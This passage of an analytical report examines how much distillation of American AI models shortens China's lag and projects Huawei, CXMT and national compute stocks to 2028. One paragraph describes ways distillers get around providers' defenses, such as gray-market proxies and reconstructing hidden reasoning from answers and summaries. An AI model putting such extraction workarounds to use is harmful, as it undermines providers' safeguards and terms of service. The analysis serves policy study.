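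The 13-month figure is plausible, since the growth rates in the earlier worked example give 12 months and Egan's slightly slower rates give 13. But the total for distillation is only as reliable as the 16-to-1 ratio, which sources describe differently. ChinaTalk applies it to laboratories, 80,000 Hours to the two countries, and Live Trading News to training compute.

A ratio of 16 to 1 is believable between laboratories, but as a national ratio it would be more than twice the middle estimate for the end of 2025. The five American developers that Epoch AI studied used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their Chinese counterparts used a sixteenth of that, or about 380,000, they would have used less than a fifth of the 2.1 million available to all Chinese companies. Most Chinese compute would then have gone to other work, such as recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller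 developers.

A moderate error in the compute ratio would change the expected lead considerably. If Chinese laboratories had twice as much compute as IFP thought, the lead would drop by about three months, almost half of what IFP attributes to distillation. At a ratio of 7 to 1, the standard growth rates give a lead of nine months, which leaves about two months unexplained. The two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models would account for them.

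The R1 experiments are also a weak guide to what Chinese companies gain from American models. Hindustan Times describes what is probably one of these experiments. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek had complete access to the stronger model, and the small model started out much weaker. A Chinese company that distills Claude sees only part of what Claude produces, and its own model may already be nearly as good.

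IFP also takes a policy position, recommending that federal agencies help the industry counter distillation and that Congress tighten controls on chips. ChinaTalk considers IFP's estimate the best available but says the evidence behind it is scarce. According to Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly concludes that the lag could almost double without distillation.

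### How distillation works and how much of it there is

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in a 2015 paper that Toner (2026) cites in her Senate testimony on the subject. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, records the answers, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute is over what American officials call adversarial distillation, in which a company uses a rival's model as the teacher in violation of the rival's terms of service.

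Distillation saves the most compute on skills that take a lot of compute to discover. American companies now use over half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, it needs about 100 attempts to produce one good example. A student model can learn from that example without using compute on the 99 failures.

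The Center for a New American Security points to two more advantages of distillation (CNAS 2026). American data centers generate the answers, so Chinese companies can use their own chips for other work. Once one Chinese developer releases a model with the copied skills, others can distill that model without contacting an American company.

Most of the evidence on scale comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026 it reported 16 million exchanges with Chinese developers, about 13 million of them in a MiniMax campaign focused on coding by AI agents. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Only Anthropic has the account records, so outsiders cannot check these counts.

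OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security quotes the company's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

The reported 180 million messages are 225 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per message, they would contain 180 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0. That would be very little data for pre-training but a lot for the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

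A count of messages still does not show how much any model improved. The forecaster Wildeford calls the size of the effect "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Training on another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training, and sometimes the model does not improve.

Chinese publications confirm that the practice exists. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examined academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found descriptions of distillation, including the adversarial kind. The researchers behind those papers most wanted the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. According to Asia Times, DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had used distillation to train its V3 model, but this doesn't show that it used another company's model, because a company can also distill from its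 own. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That doesn't establish distillation either, because a model can pick up those names from the large amount of text on the internet that the chatbots wrote.

Chinese officials reject accusations of distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Live Trading News. In late July Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models, La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

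### Other ways to stay close

Followers can catch up quickly without copying answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers change jobs, talk to each other or reconstruct a method from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a laboratory can then commit people and chips to it with less risk. A small academic team with far less compute than Google DeepMind came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. China's average lag is also seven months.

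ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by staying close behind, including distillation, theft, research gossip and lower prices. American laboratories pay a premium for new training data and simulated reinforcement learning tasks, which suppliers often sell to others months later for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting shortens the lag by somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months, and estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no one to follow.

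The effect of talent on the lag is harder to express in months. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. But many of them work in the United States, so the figure does not show that Chinese laboratories have better staff. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that there is no obvious reason to expect laboratories with little compute to find better algorithms faster than laboratories with plenty, which can run more experiments.

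Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of the combined size of these effects. Cunningham estimates that Grok 4's training took about 27 times as many operations as K3's pre-training. K3 came out a year after Grok 4 and, if it was six months behind the leaders, matched American models newer than Grok 4. That would mean at least a 27-fold gain in efficiency in one year. Cunningham's estimate leaves out the later stages of K3's training. If K3 was trained on twice as many tokens as he assumed, and the later stages took as much compute as pre-training, the gain would be about sevenfold, still more than the standard figure of 3.

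A 16-fold compute gap would produce a lag of 6.5 months if the compute needed to match an existing model fell about 33-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range of 16 to 60. But MIRI's figures combine the effects of new algorithms, better data and distillation, in which later models learn from earlier ones, so they cannot be used to show that distillation is unimportant.

The effects of offshore and smuggled chips are also hard to separate from those of distillation. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests Chinese laboratories trained six of their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand and also used data it had taken from American laboratories. If both claims about Moonshot are true, nobody outside the company can tell how much the chips and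 the data each contributed to K3.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports tougher measures against China, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than it fits independent research. But the lag formula also gives a steady lag without distillation whenever the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same. Fast imitation of published methods would also produce one.

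Differences between skills could be more informative. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have distilled most heavily in coding, and that coding is also where they are closest to American models. This would be expected if distillation works, but a laboratory can also improve quickly at coding through its own reinforcement learning, because it can check code automatically by running it.

The evidence shows only that a large American advantage in compute has coexisted with a lag of months. A smaller compute ratio between individual training runs than between the countries' totals, fast imitation, better data and distillation could each explain a good part of why the lag is so short. The American advantage may still have mattered, because with equal compute Chinese laboratories might have had no lag at all.

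### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

At the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that American laboratories could devote enormous amounts of compute to the next generation of research, while his team needed most of its chips to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same conference that the gap might be widening despite the success of Chinese open models.

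Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic. He considered the odds quite good, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce others' discoveries and often improve on them. But he said the outcome would depend partly on whether China could solve its chipmaking problems and whether more of its researchers would take risks on new ideas.

Lin's explanation is consistent with the view in Heim's RAND commentary that a chip shortage limits a whole industry more than any single training run. Yao's argument better explains how a country stays a few months behind than how it gets ahead, since a follower can reproduce only what a leader has already found. All three men ran laboratories that would benefit from more chips, so they had some reason to emphasize the shortage.

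Other Chinese executives have said much the same. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic says the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026 as a test

American companies have started to block distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90 to 99% drop in the data distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

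Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese gray market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models learn a lot from the reconstruction. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding ability less than mathematical ability, because when Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see and record each action.

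If distillation accounts for half of the expected lead, an effective block should lengthen the lag by several months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the lag could grow to nine months, but attributes this to export controls and immature Chinese chips and software as well as the action against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes Washington and American AI companies as tightening access to chips and models at the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not show which restriction had caused it.

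The timing may help a little in telling the causes apart, because the companies' measures already affect what Chinese developers can collect, whereas the remote-access rule gives existing foreign data centers until February 2027 to get a license. If the lag grows in early 2027, the limits on distillation would be the more likely cause. A lag that stays at six or seven months would be harder to interpret, because Chinese developers can keep training on answers they collected before the block.

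## Projecting chip production to 2028

China's compute in 2028 will depend largely on how many AI chips its own factories can make, if Nvidia's halt to licensed sales in China and the American limits on remote access both last. The most detailed forecasts differ by millions of chips, but they all put the output of Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, at a few percent of Nvidia's or less.

### From wafers to finished chips

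A production model follows a chip through the factory:

1. *Logic.* A foundry such as SMIC prints dies onto a silicon wafer. The share that works is the yield.
2. *Memory.* A memory maker prints DRAM dies on other wafers, thins them and stacks them into HBM. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being sound, only 66% of the stacks work.
3. *Packaging.* A packaging plant joins logic and memory, and loses some of both when a package fails.
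4. *Performance.* Multiplying the number of finished chips by the speed of each gives total output in H100e.

The scarcest input limits how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose SMIC supplies Huawei with 10,000 wafers in a month for the Ascend 950DT, which has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each. A wafer has room for about 140 dies. If 35% of them work, Huawei gets about 50 working dies per wafer, enough for 250,000 chips. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT also needs four stacks of HBM. If memory makers deliver only 200,000 stacks, Huawei can assemble 50,000 chips. If 80% of those work, it ends up with 40,000, equivalent to about 20,000 H100e. Huawei could double that output by getting twice as much memory, but not by getting more wafers.

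The 35% yield follows from an illustration by Epoch AI, in which 70% of Huawei's small phone chips (137 square millimeters) work. Defects fall at random, so large dies catch more of them:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

A 70% yield on the phone chip means 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, 35% of the 950's dies would work, but only 18% of the 665-square-millimeter dies in the older 910C. A wafer would supply 25 of the 950s or seven of the 910Cs. Although the 950 is slower, making it would give Huawei more than twice as much computing power per wafer.

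### The memory behind 1.5 million Ascends

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by asking where the memory for each chip could come from.

| Memory source | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
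| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese firms bought HBM before the American ban took effect. Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks and assumes Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. A fifth of the packages fail, so those chips used up 7.6 million stacks, and the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei probably used smuggled HBM in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

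The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which it converts into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the result speculative. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe the same two distributors in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, but they thought this route had already closed.

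Epoch AI expects the stockpile, the source of almost 40% of 2026's computing power, to run out that year. Huawei's output could therefore fall in 2027 even if Chinese memory makers grow quickly.

Evidence published since Epoch AI's September report also casts doubt on the supply of Chinese HBM. In November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line produces anything. If Huawei got no usable Chinese HBM in 2026, its output would be about 760,000 H100e instead of 880,000.

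Tom's Hardware also lists a Huawei card built on the 950PR as having 112 gigabytes of HBM, whereas Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something closer to phone memory. Huawei calls both its memory designs HBM and does not name the manufacturer, so the label is weak evidence of which kind of memory the chip uses. If the 950PR does use conventional HBM, Huawei has a source of it that Epoch AI's model does not include.

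### Huawei and Nvidia in 2028

For later years, Epoch AI's main scenario counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many HBM wafers CXMT starts each month, which is 5,000 for late 2025, 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. The scenario assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

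Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and assumes it takes five months to turn a started wafer into a finished chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's production climbed steadily, it started about 100,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 at a constant 30,000 a month. These two assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

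The result for 2028 is just under 1 million H100e for Huawei and nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and how much it gets out of each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic speed | about 200× | about 100× |
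| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Multiplying the first factor by the per-gigabyte factor for the same year gives the total advantage, which is about 200 (73 × 2.7) in the first year and about 100 (11 × 9) in 2028. China's memory shortage eases considerably over the two years, but Nvidia's faster chips offset most of the benefit. By 2028 the two factors contribute about equally to the gap.

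Huawei does better when chip output is measured by memory bandwidth. Its output using Chinese HBM would grow from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. AI chips' memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than their arithmetic speed, so being three or four years behind puts Huawei at less of a disadvantage.

The scenario requires higher yields as well as more wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM grows almost twelvefold, from 23 million gigabytes in 2026 to about 270 million in 2028. Additional wafers account for roughly a sixfold increase, so each wafer has to supply nearly twice as much usable memory. In late October, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. The required improvement looks achievable, since even double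 CXMT's yield would be below SK Hynix's.

A delay is a bigger risk. If CXMT expanded its HBM wafer production a year later than planned, Huawei's memory supply in 2028 would be about half as large, even at the yields Epoch AI assumes.

The ninefold advantage per gigabyte depends on the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is not finished. Nvidia first planned to give the chip about a terabyte of memory, but the worldwide HBM shortage has led it to consider versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes and a speed of 38 petaFLOP/s in FP4. If the chip had a terabyte and reached 70 petaFLOP/s, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would do less than half as much arithmetic per gigabyte, and the total gap would be closer to 50-fold than 100-fold. Across the full range of its assumptions, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold.

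Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible, and Huawei would probably run short of logic dies before it could use that much HBM. At the yields in the worked example, making 11 million H100e would take about 90,000 SMIC wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's entire capacity for such advanced chips at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027.

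### How earlier forecasts have fared

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that HBM had replaced logic as the limit on Huawei's production. They estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Huawei also had a reserve of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of export controls. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but would make fewer than a million without foreign HBM, because CXMT could supply only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

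The worked example supports them on logic, because making all the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support is also close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But they didn't account for Huawei's ability to change the design. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models, yet half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate use it. A model based on the scarcest input can be wrong if a company finds a way to use less of it.

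*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gives two forecasts. One follows the higher public estimates, and the other doubles them to show that Huawei would stay far behind even then.

| Forecast of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 chips | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million | 4 million |
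| High case as a share of Nvidia's computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Epoch AI's later estimates | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million (under 4%) | – |

McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate and four times the US government's, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months before his forecast. The 800,000 figure is now the usual estimate of Huawei's 2025 production. Epoch AI uses it, and IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The number McGuire chose as an extreme assumption was therefore about right, and his middle case for 2025 was too low by half.

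McGuire's 2026 ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's is closer to Epoch AI's current forecast than his chip counts are, but partly by luck. His high case assumed Huawei would produce about 1.3 million H100e, nearly 50% more than Epoch AI now expects. He also calculated that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which implies some 33 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million. The two overestimates largely cancel, so both forecasts put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's.

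The same kind of calculation implies that McGuire expected around 150 million H100e from Nvidia in 2027, more than Epoch AI now forecasts for 2028. He relied on Nvidia's published roadmap, but the denser Rubin Ultra systems have since been delayed to 2028. Because such delays happen, company roadmaps are a risky basis for forecasting either side's production.

Forecasters have thus been fairly reliable in predicting that Huawei would produce a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, but much less reliable in predicting how many chips it would make. Nvidia produces so much that doubling Huawei's output raises the ratio by only a few percentage points. For a Chinese company waiting for chips, however, the difference between 400,000 and 800,000 Huawei chips matters more than that ratio.

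Huawei's output is uncertain even for 2026. In April, DIGITIMES (2026) expected Chinese designers to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end chips that year, with Huawei accounting for more than half. Huawei's share could be 1.5 million chips or only slightly more than one million.

### Cambricon, Alibaba, Google and other designers

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out much of the industry in both countries. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025, and Huawei shipped only about half of them. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 each.

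McGuire argued that including designers other than Nvidia and Huawei would show a larger American lead. He calculated that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add 12% to Huawei's 2025 computing power in his high case, while Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's. But IDC's count includes almost 840,000 Chinese chips from companies other than Huawei. If they were as powerful as Cambricon's best, they would add about 34% to Huawei's total, as Google's do to Nvidia's. Many are probably weaker, and the American side also has Amazon's and AMD's chips, so McGuire is probably right that the American lead would be larger, but the effect is smaller than his example suggests.

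American companies other than Nvidia are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The third-quarter chips alone have more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in all of 2026.

The HBM shares in Epoch AI's model allow a rough estimate of total production in 2028. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2028. If the buyers of the other 56% got half as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, they would add about 64 million H100e to Nvidia's 100 million. Chinese designers that buy the rest of CXMT's memory would raise China's total from Huawei's 1 million to about 1.5 million, if they used it as efficiently as Huawei. The ratio would be about 110 to 1, close to the ratio between Nvidia and Huawei alone, but counting only those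 two companies would leave out a third or more of each side's total.

### What could make Chinese output grow faster

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the market research firm Futurum, contains some of the boldest predictions. Futurum expects SMIC to make 5-nanometer chips at good yields by the end of 2027, CXMT to have memory comparable to HBM4 by 2028, and American controls to stop having any real effect that year. Much of its case is based on revenue, including a 20-fold increase at CXMT in under three years. But revenue is a poor measure of HBM capacity because CXMT sells mostly ordinary memory and prices are soaring. Futurum also wrote in May that CXMT was shipping the equivalent of HBM3E. According to The Standard, however, CXMT was still preparing for limited production in October, and its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

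A better case for rapid growth starts with the chips Huawei already makes that don't need HBM. On September 17, after Epoch AI had published its report, Huawei announced another PR chip, the 960PR, for the third quarter of 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). Huawei has not said what memory the chip will use. If it uses the same type as the 950PR, Epoch AI's scenario for 2028 leaves out a large part of Huawei's production.

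SMIC's wafer output would then set the limit. If half of its 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027 went to chips like the 950, Huawei could make about 9.6 million of them a year at the yields in the worked example, or 4.8 million H100e. Patel and colleagues thought 5 million 910Cs were possible with unlimited memory, which is about 4 million H100e. Either figure would be four or five times Epoch AI's main forecast for 2028 and 4 to 5% of Nvidia's output. If SMIC also doubled its yield, the share could approach 10%. Huawei's own chip plants, which Patel and colleagues say could eventually outproduce SMIC, might raise it further.

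Customers may not want that many 950PRs, because they also need chips with faster memory to generate answers, and those chips require HBM. DeepSeek plans to order the 950DT, which is one of these chips, and Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%, citing scarce components.

New memory plants could raise production in 2027 and 2028. CXMT has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware reports that a larger factory in Shanghai should begin volume production in 2027, and that with two others CXMT could pass 600,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues had expected only 490,000 in 2030. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant matches the plans in Epoch AI's model, but if it is a finished stack, the plant could supply enough memory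 for only about 90,000 950DTs a year.

CXMT has the money to expand, with a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But its main business had a gross margin of almost 85% in the first half of the year, mostly from ordinary memory. Every wafer it switches to HBM reduces its sales of ordinary memory, and most of the resulting HBM currently fails. Beijing may want more AI memory than CXMT would choose to make for profit. Huawei would also have to share CXMT's HBM with other chip designers, since T-Head and Cambricon are testing its HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

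Huawei's faster chips will help less than its roadmap suggests. In September it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, so customers could get a chip twice as fast as the 950 most of a year earlier. Epoch AI's figures imply that each Ascend in 2028 will have about 280 gigabytes of HBM, about three times as much as the 96-gigabyte 950DT. As long as memory is scarce, making chips with twice the speed but three times the memory reduces the total computing power Huawei can produce. Huawei could avoid this by selling a version with less memory, as Epoch AI assumes it is doing with the 950DT.

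The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process would make transistors only about 20% denser, so Huawei needs to find the remaining factor of about 3.3 elsewhere, mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a failed package wastes more silicon when it holds more dies. Even if the 970 arrives on time, few will ship before 2029.

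Chinese lithography machines will probably matter even later. SMIC prints its best chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML, which shine 193-nanometer light through a layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps, but ASML cannot sell them to China. Chinese companies have begun to produce their own DUV machines and plan to ship about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong (RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026)). ASML makes 130 a year (James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026)).

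China imported roughly 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The 25 Chinese machines would equal about 14% of that number. Factories may need many months to get them ready for production, and some critical parts still come from Japan. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that the same forecast puts commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. Before 2028, the machines would be most useful as a backup if allied governments cut off ASML's remaining sales to China.

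Chinese EUV machines are further away. TrendForce reports that a prototype completed in early 2025 can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip. In October the startup Langdao Silex displayed a light source and claimed an output of 15 watts, while ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019 (The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*). Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date.

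Huawei's main plan for working around its lack of EUV is to stack two layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. Tiny copper pads connect the layers, so signals take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. The first phone chip built this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, arrived on October 1, 2026 (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)). Huawei reports that it fits 54% more transistors in the same area. It also claims a 41% cut in power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but it measured these at different settings, so the chip cannot deliver both at once.

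The launch shows that Huawei can stack a small chip, but stacking an AI chip is much harder. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter AI dies would work, and only 1 to 2% of two-die stacks would have two good dies. Huawei can avoid most of that waste by testing dies before it bonds them, but each finished stack would still use two good dies and have to shed hundreds of watts of heat. China can import most of the bonding equipment without restriction. Huawei nevertheless plans no stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack more advanced logic in its Feynman chips.

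China's memory shortage could ease considerably by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for that year, Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, still only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

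## Projecting the national gap to 2028: imports, electricity, money and policy

A country's compute in 2028 will depend on more than its chip production. China can also import chips, smuggle memory or rent servers abroad, and the United States has to find electricity for the chips it buys. A projection of the gap starts with each country's current stock of chips, adds three years of new chips and subtracts the old ones that operators switch off.

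### A simple stock model

The calculation below is a rough illustration that combines published forecasts with several assumptions. No research institute has issued it as a projection. All figures are in H100e.

| | United States | China, domestic memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 14 million | 1.7 million |
| Added in 2026 | 25.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Added in 2027 | 55.5 million | 0.9 million |
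| Added in 2028 | 123 million | 1.9 million |
| Retired by the end of 2028 | 2.2 million | 0.3 million |
| Stock at the end of 2028 | 216 million | 5.8 million |

The inputs are:

- *Starting stocks.* The American figure is close to 14 million whether one counts the chips in the country or those its five largest owners hold. The Chinese figure includes the median estimate of smuggled chips but no rented ones.
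- *American additions.* Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If the buyers of the world's other HBM get half as much computing power from each gigabyte, total production outside China is 34 million in 2026 and 164 million in 2028. Steady growth between those two years gives 74 million for 2027. The United States gets 75% each year, between its 72% share since 2022 and the 78% reported for early 2026.
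- *Chinese additions in 2026.* Huawei makes 880,000 H100e and four other Chinese designers about 440,000. Another 300,000 arrive as Nvidia chips, legally or not, which is a guess based on the autumn's Hopper sales and a low reading of IDC's count for the first half of the year.
- *Chinese additions in 2027 and 2028.* Chips with Chinese-made HBM add 0.5 million and then 1.5 million. Chips with cheaper memory, like the 950PR, stay at about 0.4 million a year.
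- *Retirements.* Chips last five years, so those installed in 2023 or earlier are gone by the end of 2028. At past growth rates, they made up about 16% of the stock at the end of 2025.

The American lead in AI compute grows from 8 to 1 at the end of 2025 to 37 to 1 at the end of 2028. China's stock more than triples in that time, but the American stock grows 15-fold.

Three other cases add to China's 5.8 million:

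| Chinese case | Extra compute | China's stock in 2028 | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic memory only | – | 5.8 million | 37 |
| A million H200s a year in 2027 and 2028 | 2 million | 7.8 million | 28 |
| Large-scale smuggled memory in 2028 | 10 million | 15.8 million | 14 |
| Widespread offshore rental | 10.5 million | 16.3 million | 13 |
| All three additions together | 22.5 million | 28.3 million | 8 |

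The smuggling case uses Epoch AI's extreme scenario for smuggled HBM, which is close to an upper limit because Huawei would probably run out of logic dies first.

The rental case starts from the 560,000 H100e that Chinese companies may have been renting in late 2026. It bases later growth on an estimate from the investment bank Jefferies. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jefferies thought the new remote-access rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data center revenue in 2027. If all of that money would have bought chips for Chinese renters, the midpoint of the range would buy 3.3 million H100e at the B300's price of about $16,000 per H100e. The case assumes that 2028 would add twice that amount.

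Offshore rental affects the ratio most and has the weakest evidence of any input. Jefferies' estimate may include sales to other customers in Southeast Asia. If rented chips stayed at a fifth of China's compute, the ratio would be 30 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. But newer chips will offer more computing power per dollar than the B300, which would make the rental case too low.

Chinese factories could also do better than the first case assumes. If SMIC used half its advanced wafers for chips that need no HBM, those chips could add 4.8 million H100e a year in 2027 and 2028 instead of 0.4 million, and the ratio would fall to about 15 to 1. Smuggling finished chips at the 2025 pace of roughly 500,000 H100e a year would alone lower the ratio only to 32 to 1.

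The gap therefore grows in every case except the one that combines smuggling, rental and approved exports, which leaves it about where it was at the end of 2025. That case would require the US government to approve exports and fail to stop smuggling and rental, and the Chinese government to let the chips in.

### How many H200s China could buy

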